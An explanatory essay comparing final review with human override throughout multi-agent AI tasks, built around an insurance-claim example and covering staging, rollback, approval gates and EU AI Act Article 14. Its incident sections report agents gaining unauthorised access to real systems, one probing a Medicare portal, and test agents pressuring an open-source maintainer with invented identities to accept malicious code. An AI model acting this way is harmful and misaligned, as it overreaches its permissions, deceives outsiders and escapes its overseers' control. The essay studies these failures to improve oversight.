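# Human Override of Multi-Agent AI Systems: Authority Throughout the Task or Review at the End

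## Agents, task stages and the forms of human override

Human override of a multi-agent AI system is a person's power to block, pause, change, stop or reverse what a group of AI agents does. Such systems now carry out long tasks with little supervision. They send messages, edit records and move money, and many of these actions take effect before anyone sees a finished result. Designers and researchers disagree about whether a person should be able to step in only once the work is complete or at any time from the moment an agent joins the system.

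### What agents do

An AI agent is a language model with software around it that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. "Plans" here means producing the kind of output that people associate with planning. The surrounding software, or harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back. It can also include a checkpoint for human approval. In a travel-expense example from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), the harness might forbid the agent to submit anything until the user confirms it.

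An agent acts through tool calls. The model writes the name of an operation and its details, such as "pay", an account number and an amount. The harness then runs that operation on a real system and returns the result. The call is only text until the harness runs it, so the moment before it runs is a natural point for a person or a program to intervene.

A multi-agent system contains two or more agents that can affect one another. Often an orchestrator splits the task, hands the parts to sub-agents and collects their results. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in several industries, found that by mid-2026 few organisations outside software development were deliberately connecting agents in this way. The customer-facing systems they saw tended to pass a case from one agent to the next, often with only one agent active at a time.

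Insurance is an early exception. Allianz uses seven agents in Australia to process claims for food that spoils in a power cut. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, separate agents check the cover, the weather and signs of fraud, another calculates the amount, and the last writes a summary for a person, who decides on the payment.

In a hypothetical example, an insurer with a similar system receives a larger claim, for 4,000 euros, from a customer whose kitchen pipe has burst. An orchestrator divides the work among five agents, which handle intake, documents, fraud checks, payment and letters. The insurer is the principal, the party on whose behalf the agents act. A claims supervisor is the operator, who oversees the agents while they run. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes affected people like the customer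 from principals and operators because they bear the consequences without having delegated or operated anything, and so need their own ways to complain and seek a remedy.

### Registration, execution and output release

Before the payment agent handles a claim, the insurer has to register it by giving it an identity, naming the person responsible for it and setting its permissions. Here it may pay up to 5,000 euros per claim, and only into the account on the policy file. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a governance system for agents with different owners in which a sub-agent inherits the responsible person, or human principal, of the agent that created it. Permissions also need an inheritance rule. In *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents stay within the authority a user granted, delegation may copy or narrow authority but never widen it. Under that rule, the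 orchestrator can tell the payment agent to pay at most 4,000 euros on this claim but cannot raise the 5,000 euro limit.

In the execution stage, the intake agent reads the customer's form and opens a file. The document agent takes the figures from her photographs and the plumber's invoice, and emails her for a missing page. The fraud agent compares the claim with earlier ones and queries a database that several insurers share. The payment agent then prepares a transfer, and the letters agent drafts the decision. None of these steps gives the agents permission to pay. *MasDrift* treats neither the readiness of a task nor agreement among the agents as authorisation by the user.

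At output release, the system sends out the finished result, in this case the payment order to the bank and the decision letter to the customer. Software can check outputs at this stage too. Ruan and Zhang include a gate that blocks any output that breaks fixed rules. Where execution ends and release begins depends on how the insurer has set up the system. If the payment agent may pay as soon as the fraud check is clear, the money goes out during execution, before anyone reviews the finished file. The email and the database query go out before release whether or not the payment does.

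### What can be undone, and the commit point

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes by what it takes to undo them. Reading the policy leaves nothing to undo. Opening a file or setting a fraud flag is reversible, because a second action restores the exact earlier state. Sending an email is compensable, because a correction may leave matters in an acceptable state even though nobody can unsend the email. A settled payment is irreversible. They argue that the limits on undoing the last two classes come from the actions themselves, so a more capable agent cannot remove them. An organisation can only change the tools or postpone the irreversible steps.

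The same paper measures how forgiving a task is by the share of its tools that either change nothing or are exactly reversible. Suppose the claims system has eight tools: three that read, three that make reversible changes, one that sends messages and one that pays. The ratio is 6/8, or 0.75. This can make the task look more forgiving than it is, because the measure ignores stakes and counts the tool that pays out 4,000 euros the same as the one that sets a flag.

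The classes also depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. Zhai and colleagues list a database query among the actions that change nothing. Yet the fraud agent's query reveals to an outside organisation that this customer has filed a claim, and no later action can undo that disclosure. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), who built software that holds back agents' actions for checking, use a stricter definition in *Cordon*. They consider an effect committed when it becomes durable or visible outside, beyond what the system can automatically roll back, and they count a network request as an outside effect.

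The commit point is the moment after which the agent can no longer withdraw an action. Suppose the payment agent drafts the transfer at 14:00 and puts it in the insurer's own queue at 14:05, and the queue sends it to the bank at 14:10. Until 14:10, the supervisor can cancel the transfer by deleting the queue entry. After that, the insurer depends on the bank or the customer to get the 4,000 euros back. Every outward action on a claim has its own commit point, including that morning's email and database query, and the payment is the most expensive of these actions.

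An approval can become outdated in the minutes before the commit point. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) addresses this interval, when permissions, targets and approvals may all change. If the supervisor approves the transfer at 14:05 and someone changes the customer's account number at 14:07, the payment about to go out is not the one she approved. The paper proposes tying the approval to the exact action and checking the current state again at the moment of commitment.

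### The forms of override

"Override" covers at least nine different powers, and they do different things to the claim.

| Form | What the supervisor does | What happens to the 4,000-euro claim |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse admission | Keeps an agent out at registration | The new payment agent never gains access to the bank; a clerk pays instead |
| Veto an action | Blocks one proposed step | The transfer does not go out; the other agents carry on |
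| Pause | Halts the work and keeps its state | The file, fraud result and draft letter wait until she resumes |
| Redirect | Changes the instructions mid-task | The agents deduct a 300-euro excess and prepare 3,700 euros |
| Take over | Does the work herself | She rings the plumber, settles the amount and enters the payment |
| Cancel | Ends the task | The agents drop the claim; someone has to start it afresh |
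| Revoke permissions | Withdraws an agent's access | The payment agent can pay neither this claim nor any other |
| Withhold output | Keeps the finished result inside | The payment order and letter are complete but go nowhere |
| Reverse | Undoes or makes good what has taken effect | The insurer reopens the file, sends a correction and asks for the money back |

Only the last row covers actions past their commit point, and its remedy is the weakest because "reversing" the settled payment means little more than asking for the money back.

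The powers also differ in reach, as a working laboratory system shows. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs samples on instruments under four human controls. A person approves each campaign of experiments once, including its method, candidate samples and budget. A switch revokes the agent's permission to execute, with effect before its next action that changes anything. A stop control cancels the agent's current turn. The emergency stop goes further: it revokes execution, refuses later submissions and freezes the campaign's scheduled wake-ups until someone releases it. In a claims system built on that pattern, a supervisor who pressed the ordinary stop would end what the payment agent was doing at that moment. To be sure it did not wake and try again, she would need the emergency stop. (Whether a stop order reaches every sub-agent in time is a separate problem.)

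Redirecting is the least familiar power, because most agent software offers a choice between waiting for the result and throwing the work away. Zhai and colleagues tested software that responds to a new instruction by finding the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with it. The software returns to the point just before that action, compensates for what it can and replans the rest. If the supervisor remembers the 300-euro excess after a letter promising 4,000 euros has gone out, the system keeps the document and fraud work, sends a correction and prepares a new payment. Over 1,008 runs, the quality of the results was not statistically distinguishable from that of a complete restart, and the method wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. However, the tools were simulated and already labelled by reversibility class. An insurer would first have to label its own, and the fraud query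 shows how easily a label can be wrong.

### Approval, interruption and inspection

A person can be asked for approval, watch with the power to interrupt, or inspect the work afterwards. Discussions of oversight often conflate these forms, which are easiest to distinguish by what happens if the person does nothing. At an approval gate, the 4,000 euros are not sent. If the person is watching, the payment goes out unless they interrupt it. If they inspect the work after payment, the money has already gone and they can only start a correction.

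The phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" mark part of this difference. In the debate over autonomous weapons, a human in the loop must trigger the weapon's action, while a human on the loop may abort it. An approval gate puts the supervisor in the loop for that payment, and a live view with a stop button puts her on the loop. Someone who reads the file a week later is in neither position. Companies use the terms more loosely, so a system's label is a poor guide to what its supervisor can do. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, for example, describes "human-in-the-loop" oversight as designated people who monitor the AI and can intervene or correct outcomes, which would count as on the loop in the weapons debate.

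"Afterwards" is also ambiguous, because a review can follow the agent's work but come before its results are committed. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent software, describes a common pattern in which the agent acts and a person inspects the results before the system commits them or continues. That person can still withhold the payment, whereas an auditor next month cannot. The paper also describes escalation triggers, which let agents run alone until a warning sign appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence. Insurers already mix these arrangements. Allianz processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025 without human involvement, while its Australian food claims go to an experienced handler whenever the system points towards a rejection.

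### Holding authority and using it

A person with the right to intervene throughout a task does not have to approve every step. The supervisor may be able to stop the payment agent at any time but do so only twice a year. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which the user reviews and approves a whole plan at the start and can still intervene at any point while the agent carries it out. Anthropic introduced this mode partly because users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval requests, a problem known as approval fatigue.

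Usage figures for the same product suggest that people gradually adopt this arrangement on their own. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Over the same range, interruptions rise from about 5% of work steps to around 9%. Because experienced users approve less but intervene more, counting approvals is a bad way to measure control. The figures don't measure whether the interruptions came in time or were right, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from the rest at the outset.

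Formal authority to override a system may also fail to give a supervisor effective control. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of such control, and *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that people take time to respond, so the action may already be under way when they do. A supervisor who notices the wrong account number at 14:09, for example, has one minute to intervene.

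### Three positions

Supporters of final review want the agents to work undisturbed and a person to inspect the finished claim. Supporters of override throughout want a person to be able to intervene at any time in all three stages, from admitting the payment agent to releasing the letter. A third group wants people to set the limits before the task begins and software to enforce them. The groups disagree about whether a stop order takes effect before the commit point, whether people judge well when they intervene, how many agents one supervisor can follow, and who is responsible for the 4,000 euros when somebody could have intervened and did not.

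## The case for reviewing only the finished work

Under final review, the insurer's five agents run without interruption until the claim is ready. The supervisor then opens one file with the policy, the photographs, the plumber's invoice, the fraud result, a payment order for 4,000 euros and a draft letter, and either releases the package or sends it back.

The best reason to wait is that some mistakes show up only when someone looks at the whole task. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that investigates a computer outage. It reads the system's logs, which happen to contain a secret access key, summarises them and prepares a message for the engineers' chat channel. Reading the logs is necessary, summarising them is routine, and the engineers expect a message. A person reviewing each step would probably approve them all, and details of the key could end up in the channel. Chen and colleagues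 ran 45 risky workflows through checks modelled on existing defences, which caught 14 before they had a harmful effect. Their own system, which examines the task as a whole, caught all 45. However, it kept a record of which result came from which, so it had more information than a human reviewer who saw only the final message.

Reviewing only at the end also saves time. If the agents need six minutes of computing for a claim and the supervisor takes 20 minutes to answer each request, the claim takes 86 minutes with four approvals along the way and 26 minutes with one review at the end. A single request is less likely to cause approval fatigue. Because the review comes at a known point, the insurer can assign burst-pipe claims to someone who knows what plumbing repairs cost, instead of relying on whoever is on duty.

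Reviewing only the finished work also makes responsibility simpler. One person makes a single decision about the file, and an auditor can later see what she had in front of her. If she had redirected the agents twice along the way, it would be harder to say who was responsible for the figure of 3,700 euros.

All of this assumes that nothing important happens before the end.

### Holding effects back until release

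Designers can make that assumption closer to true by staging the work, so that agents change only copies and drafts, and their effects stay inside the system until someone releases them. Software development has worked this way for years. A programmer, human or AI, changes a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and then opens a merge request that shows every altered line beside the original. The main code stays as it was until a reviewer accepts the request, so a rejection wastes only the work done on the branch. Zhu and Cai suggest that a narrow coding agent with tests and a line-by-line comparison may be easier to verify than a stronger general agent that operates a live account through the screen.

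The same idea can cover other tasks. In databases, a transaction is a group of changes that must take effect together or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends the term to an agent's whole task, whose changes take effect only if the task meets the required conditions and breaks none of the rules that must always hold. Otherwise, the system rolls the changes back or compensates for them.

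Cordon, the system that Chen and colleagues built, does this with two holding areas. Changes to files are made in a shadow copy, and outward actions, such as messages and requests to other services, go into an outbox. When the work ends, the software examines the copy and the outbox together. It then either applies the changes to the real files and sends the approved items, or discards the changes and sends nothing. In the insurance example, the new claim file would sit in the shadow copy, and the payment order and letter in the outbox. Excluding the time spent waiting for approval, tasks took about a quarter less time with Cordon than without it.

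Timing the release is harder when several agents work at once. If the payment order is released while the document agent is still correcting the repair cost, it goes out with the old amount. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that holds irreversible actions until no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. It holds back only actions that someone has classified correctly, so a mislabelled fraud query would still go out.

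Few agent systems are built to undo their work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering between tasks, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### Verify-gated completion

A reviewer who looks only once needs the work to be finished when she looks, and agents sometimes report success too early. Verify-gated completion takes the decision about what counts as done away from the agents that did the work. Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, describe one system that uses it. Applied to the burst pipe, the procedure would run like this:

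1. Before the work starts, the system records the goal, the person or agent responsible and what counts as success, such as a decision with an amount that the documents support.
2. The agents do the work, and one of them proposes that the task is done. If it reports only a partial result, the system cannot treat that as a proposal to finish.
3. The proposal comes with an evidence file, which holds the invoice, the photographs and the fraud result, and also lists anything missing.
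4. A separate checker, which can read the file but not change it, tests eleven conditions. The evidence must be strong enough, for instance, the facts must be up to date, and no veto or open question may remain.
5. If all eleven hold, the system accepts the task as complete. If any of them fails or is unclear, it withholds the result. A case that can be repaired goes back with a named owner and a next step, and has to pass the same check again.

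The checker is read-only so that it cannot approve its own work. If it corrected the payment amount and then passed the file, the record would no longer separate checking from repair. The checker in this system is software, but an insurer that wanted a human final review could place the supervisor after it, so that she saw only files that had passed.

Nguyen and Tran report that 1,791 of 1,800 checks with a known outcome passed, or 99.5%. This pass rate is very little evidence of reliability, since a checker that passed everything would score 100%. Almost all the checks came from tests, drills and other activity outside production. Only 17 concerned real work, of which nine passed and eight were blocked. The records give only a generic reason for the blocks, so readers cannot tell from them whether the checker was right.

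Nguyen and Tran acknowledge that they did not compare the system with one that lacked the gate, had no real rollbacks to study and could not measure the time or money spent. They also tested a second, advisory checker that could not hold cases. It marked 518 cases as risky, but only two of them were blocked cases. If it had been able to hold cases, people would have had to clear 516 needless holds, which would have used up much of the time that final review is supposed to save.

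### Fermat's Last Theorem, a favourable case

Final review works best when a machine can check the result. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents rewrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the work took 11 days and 13 million lines of code, and the only human mathematical input was occasional high-level instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng.

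No person could have reviewed the proof's 13 million lines, and no one had to, because software could check the finished proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* explains that the platform the agents used had checked each theorem separately, so its "proved" label did not yet cover the whole chain. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform as a single project. That build would have failed if any step had been missing or if the proof had relied on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Two outside programs then checked the released files, and one confirmed that the theorem proved was the one intended.

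The task also suited final review because people had fixed the goal in one line before the start, and because a false lemma (an intermediate theorem) on day 3 could waste computing time but could not take money from anyone's bank account. An insurance claim has neither advantage, and no program can establish that 4,000 euros is the right amount for a kitchen.

Even here, checking during the work was useful. In early attempts the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively, until the team moved them to a platform with a shared map of what remained to be proved. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which exposed several false statements early. On the last day one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample before anyone had built on it. The final check alone would have kept out a false proof,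 but the agents might have spent days on dead ends.

The final check was also narrow, establishing only that the theorem follows from the axioms. The proof is hard to read, and many of its intermediate results are restricted versions of the well-known theorems they are named after. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who holds a grant to formalise the same theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result and everything about what formalisation can now do.

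A proof checker also cannot detect what agents do to the computers they run on. When Anthropic later repeated the exercise with 1,000 agents and no researcher steering them, it used other safeguards besides the final check. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how each agent worked on its own branch, in a closed environment without internet access, and a grader checked what it submitted to the shared proof. A classifier examined every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions. The team finished in 28.7 hours, so software can check every step without preventing fast work, but requiring human approval of every step by 1,000 agents would have prevented it.

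### Errors that take effect before the review

Suppose agents work without staging and get 1% of all actions wrong. Each task takes 40 actions, 4 of them irreversible. Over 1,000 tasks, the agents take 40,000 actions and make 400 errors. The reviewer has a chance to correct 360 of these. The other 40 (1,000 × 4 × 0.01) are in irreversible actions that have already taken effect when she opens the file, so even the most skilled reviewer cannot prevent them.

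Staging moves some of those 40 errors to a point where she can still catch them. If the system holds back *s* of the 4 irreversible actions and the reviewer notices a share *d* of the errors in them, the expected number of irreversible errors that take effect is

1,000 × 0.01 × (4 − *s* × *d*).

With a reviewer who notices 80% of errors, the figures are:

| Irreversible actions held back, per task | Errors that take effect before the review | Errors the reviewer misses | Total |
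|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 of 4 | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 of 4 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Because *s* and *d* are multiplied, a better reviewer doesn't reduce these errors if nothing is held back, and staging doesn't reduce them if the reviewer notices nothing.

The burst-pipe claim resembles the second row. Four of its actions go to the outside world: the email asking for a missing page, the query to the shared fraud database, the payment and the decision letter. Counting the emails and letters as irreversible is strict, since a correction can follow. The payment and the letter can wait for the supervisor, but the email and the query cannot. Staging would therefore leave 24 of the 40 errors, though it would prevent a larger share of the financial loss because it holds back the payment. The calculation also assumes that errors are evenly spread and independent.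 In practice, one wrong rule in the payment agent could cause the same error in hundreds of claims. A reviewer might spot a repeated error more easily, or might miss it every time.

### Effects that cannot wait

The email and the query have to go out early because the agents need the answers. If the email stays in the outbox, the missing page never arrives and there is no finished claim to review. The insurer could ask the supervisor to release only the email, but final review was meant to avoid approvals in the middle of the task. It could also split the claim into two tasks, one to collect documents and one to decide, with a review after each, but the email would still have to go out during the first task, before its review.

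The same difficulty arises whenever an agent has to act in order to learn something. A laboratory agent that uses each result to choose its next experiment must use up a sample to get that result. Delay itself can also do harm, for example if a repair slot or a price offer expires while the payment waits in the outbox.

Staging can also fail without anyone noticing, and a supervisor who believes that every payment is still in the outbox has no reason to call the bank. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic identified three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts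 of earlier runs. The scan missed the fourth, which dated from January 2026 and was discovered only in August. The tests ran without the safeguards used in released models, so they don't show how often ordinary agents act outside their staging.

### Errors that leave no trace in the result

Even if staging worked perfectly, a reviewer would miss some errors that leave the finished result correct. Suppose the fraud agent skips a required identity check, but the customer is genuine. The amount, the account and the letter are all correct, and the supervisor releases them. The next month, the agent skips the check again and lets an impostor through, and the file looks just as good as the first.

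In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for such cases in τ-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated airline and retail customers. They checked whether agents in runs scored as successes had also followed the rules, reported their data truthfully and respected the customer's wishes. Depending on the model and the setting, 27% to 78% of the successes contained a violation. With Mistral-Large-3, the most common violation was telling customers things that did not match the retrieved data or the company's policy.

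These percentages need some caution because the judge, GPT-5, was also one of the three models tested, and a manual analysis of 131 cases found faults in the benchmark itself. Violations also differ in how much they matter. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which examined runs on a related benchmark, found that Claude had written to the customer and called a tool in the same message in 128 of 140 runs. This broke the system's rules but did not necessarily change the outcome for anyone. Skipping an identity check is far more serious, but a score based only on the outcome misses both violations.

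A final reviewer could catch the skipped check by reading a log of all 40 actions along with the finished file. She would need more time for each claim and a log that did not depend on the agents' own account of their work.

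## The case for override authority throughout the task

A supervisor who reads the log at the end learns about the email and the fraud query only after both have gone out. Supporters of override throughout the task would keep the final review but let her act earlier. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Agents take some actions that nobody can undo, and some of these cannot wait for the final review.
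2. Agents build on one another's results, so one agent's error can spread through the rest of the task.
3. Nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance.
4. A person must therefore be able to intervene before the task ends.

All three premises hold, but in a weaker form than this.

### Irreversible actions

Staging cannot cover the email and the query, and in the earlier calculation it still let 24 of 40 irreversible errors take effect.

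The stakes of an irreversible action depend on its details as well as on the tool. Critics can fairly point out that such actions are often trivial. An email mistakenly requesting a missing page wastes a minute of the customer's time, and a supervisor who stopped the work over every such email would do more harm than the emails. But the same tool can send the customer's photographs and address to a stranger, and somebody has to be able to react to that message without treating every message as a threat.

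The premise therefore matters only for tasks in which some irreversible action is serious and cannot wait, which excludes work like the Fermat proof.

### Errors that spread

Suppose the customer uploads both the plumber's estimate and the final invoice, each for 2,000 euros. The document agent adds them and reports a loss of 4,000 euros. The fraud agent classifies that amount as normal for a burst pipe, the payment agent prepares the transfer, and the letters agent writes to the customer promising the money. The supervisor then opens a file with four entries that seem to confirm each other, although they all rest on the same mistake. If she had checked the file when the document agent finished, she could have fixed the problem with one correction.

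The obvious objection is that agents can also catch one another's errors, as one did in the Fermat project when it found a counterexample to a false lemma. How much this helps depends on how often it happens. Suppose the five claims agents work in turn and each makes an error in 2% of claims. If no agent notices the others' errors, the insurer should expect 10 errors per 100 claims. If each agent catches half of the errors that reach it, the expected number that survive is

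2 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴) ≈ 3.9 per 100 claims.

The 1 stands for the last agent, whose errors no later agent can catch, and the 0.5⁴ for the first agent, whose errors four later agents have a chance to catch. The agents' checks therefore remove about 60% of the errors, but only if their mistakes are independent. If all five agents run on the same model, they may all mistake the estimate for a second bill, and then the figure stays close to 10.

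The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on managing agents warns that interactions between agents can cause failures even when no single agent is at fault. The report also lists multi-agent systems among the areas where safety practice is least mature, so an insurer cannot simply buy a proven remedy.

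### Untested sequences

A claims system that takes 40 actions, each using one of eight tools, can call those tools in 8⁴⁰ different sequences, or about 10³⁶, which is too many for any test programme to run through. This count excludes the amounts, names and account numbers, which vary from claim to claim.

Testers don't need to check every sequence. A software limit of 5,000 euros per payment applies to all of them, and testers can also estimate the risk from a sample. If 3,000 representative test claims produce no harmful action, a standard statistical rule puts the true rate below 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. An insurer with 100,000 claims a year could still have up to 100 with harmful actions. The estimate also assumes that live claims resemble the test claims and that the testers recognised harm when they saw it.

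Testing covers only the harms people thought to look for, in conditions they thought to reproduce. A right to intervene is meant to address the rest, but the supervisor may also fail to recognise a harm that nobody foresaw.

### Why the power should belong to a person

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that something must be able to stop the task early, and a program could do that faster than a person. Supporters of human authority answer that a program stops only what somebody has described to it in advance, while a person can respond to something new.

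A better argument for override authority is that people sometimes receive information that the agents don't. Suppose the customer calls at 14:06 to say that her landlord's insurer has already paid for the repair. The agents have done their work correctly and followed every rule, but the 4,000 euros due to go out at 14:10 should not be sent. The supervisor needs a way to stop the payment. More accurate agents would not remove that need, although a better connection between the telephone system and the agents would reduce it.

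Stopping the agents can also cause harm. If she stops them all at 14:11, the transfer has already left for the bank, but the payment agent may not have recorded it in the file. The next day a clerk could find an approved claim with no payment and pay it again, and the insurer would lose 8,000 euros on a claim it did not owe. A right to stop the system is safe only if the system stops in a state that people can understand and continue from.

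### What authority adds at each stage

At registration, the supervisor can refuse an agent or admit it with narrower powers. The payment agent might start with permission to prepare transfers but not send them, and be allowed to send them after 500 claims without a serious error. The Singapore Consensus calls this approach graduated autonomy, in which an agent earns more freedom through its record. Refusing an agent at this stage causes little disruption because nothing has happened yet, but this is also when people know least about how the agent will behave. Since an orchestrator can create new sub-agents in the middle of a claim, somebody also has to decide whether each one needs its own admission or inherits its creator's limits.

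Authority throughout the task lets the supervisor act on what she learns while the work is under way. She can stop the transfer after the phone call, or correct the 4,000-euro figure before the other agents build on it. Final review can't replace this power, but it is also the hardest power to exercise, because she has to notice the problem, understand it and act before the commit point.

Supporters of both positions agree that a person should be able to withhold the payment and the letter at output release. Earlier involvement can help with this decision, because a supervisor who saw the document agent add up two bills knows which figure to check. But she may also be reluctant to reject the result if she approved the earlier steps.

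### Approving every step, or keeping the right to step in

Override throughout the task has a strict version, in which every action waits for approval, and a moderate one, in which the supervisor may intervene at any time but approves only selected actions. The workload differs greatly. With 1,000 claims, 40 actions per claim and 30 seconds for each decision, the figures are:

| Actions that wait for approval | Approvals | Time | Actions that go ahead without approval |
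|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 40,000 | 333 hours | 0 |
| The 4 outward actions | 4,000 | 33 hours | 36,000 |
| The payment only | 1,000 | 8 hours | 39,000 |

The strict version's one real advantage is that no action goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing. But it would take about two months of one person's working time for 1,000 claims, most of it spent reviewing actions such as reading the policy. It would also miss harm caused by a combination of steps, such as the leaked access key in Chen and colleagues' example. The Singapore Consensus rejects it as impossible for long chains of actions.

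The three premises don't support it either. They concern serious irreversible actions, errors that others build on, and situations nobody foresaw, and the tenth reading of a policy document is none of these. They do support requiring approval for the payment, and a human's right to stop any other action at any time.

According to the companion report, Singapore's official framework for agents lists four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, requires the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences before it takes them, and to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email. It refuses some high-risk tasks.

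The moderate version has a different weakness. In the last row of the table, 39,000 actions go ahead unless somebody notices a problem, so the right to intervene is only as useful as the warning that prompts someone to use it. Two incidents from 2026 show how important that warning is.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from one health agency. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the Australian government, as reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare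 Portal* (Coker, 2026), the agent accessed both public and non-public files there.

The consequences appear to have been limited. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's early assessment was that the agent had probably not reached any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal that its review had found no deleted data and no evidence of access to patient records, though the model had created a small test file on the server. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation.

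Any harm came from the access itself. A reviewer who found the finished answer about medical spending accurate might have had no reason to ask where the figures came from. Even a suspicious reviewer would have been too late to prevent the access. Supporters of earlier intervention have cases like this in mind.

Yet OpenAI was running the agent itself and could presumably have stopped it at any moment. It did not know what the agent was doing. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a retrospective review of what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". No group of people could watch that many runs, so a right to interrupt them would have been useless without an automatic alert. The agent's failed attempts at the first agency might have served as one.

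The warning to the victim was slow as well. OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, 29 days after its team had documented the case, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Information Age reports that the agency's staff opened the message almost 36 hours later. Had the agency known earlier, it could have closed the portal or looked for other intruders.

It is also unclear how improper the access would have looked to an observer. Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that archived versions of the site's code directed visitors to a part of the service that required no login. At that point, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. If the site did offer this route, a supervisor might have seen the agent follow an ordinary link and let it continue. OpenAI has acknowledged that the access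 was unauthorised, but this uncertainty makes the case weaker evidence that a human observer would have intervened.

### The UK cyber test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more serious incident in July. It ran a cyber security challenge 122 times to measure what seven models could do. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

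In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it noted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people's vigilance.

Here people did use their authority to stop the agents successfully. AISI's security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. However, the agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July. The alert came from general network monitoring, because nobody had built a monitor for the test itself. AISI says such a monitor could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and it is now introducing one.

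The incident also supports the premise about spreading errors, in a form the claims example does not include. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse what it had set up. Later agents found and used this material. AISI was assessing the agents independently and had not designed them as a team, so an order to stop the first agent would not have removed what it had left for the others.

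This case also partly supports final review, because the maintainer who blocked the malicious code was examining a finished proposal before it took effect. That review protected the code but not the maintainer from deception, since the messages and false identities had reached real people before anyone decided whether to accept the code.

In both incidents, an earlier decision about access mattered at least as much as any chance to interrupt. AISI had accepted open internet access for older models and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as newer ones became more capable. It will now require a justification each time, which is a form of control at registration. Neither incident shows how often ordinary agents behave this way, since both occurred in organisations training or testing models without the normal safeguards.

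### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts a version of the moderate position into law. It sets special duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and Article 14 covers human oversight.

The article first requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". A review of the finished result would hardly satisfy this requirement for a system whose actions take effect as it works. Oversight measures must also be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so an agent that pays claims by itself needs more of them than a program that sorts letters.

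The article then lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of the human tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
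- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

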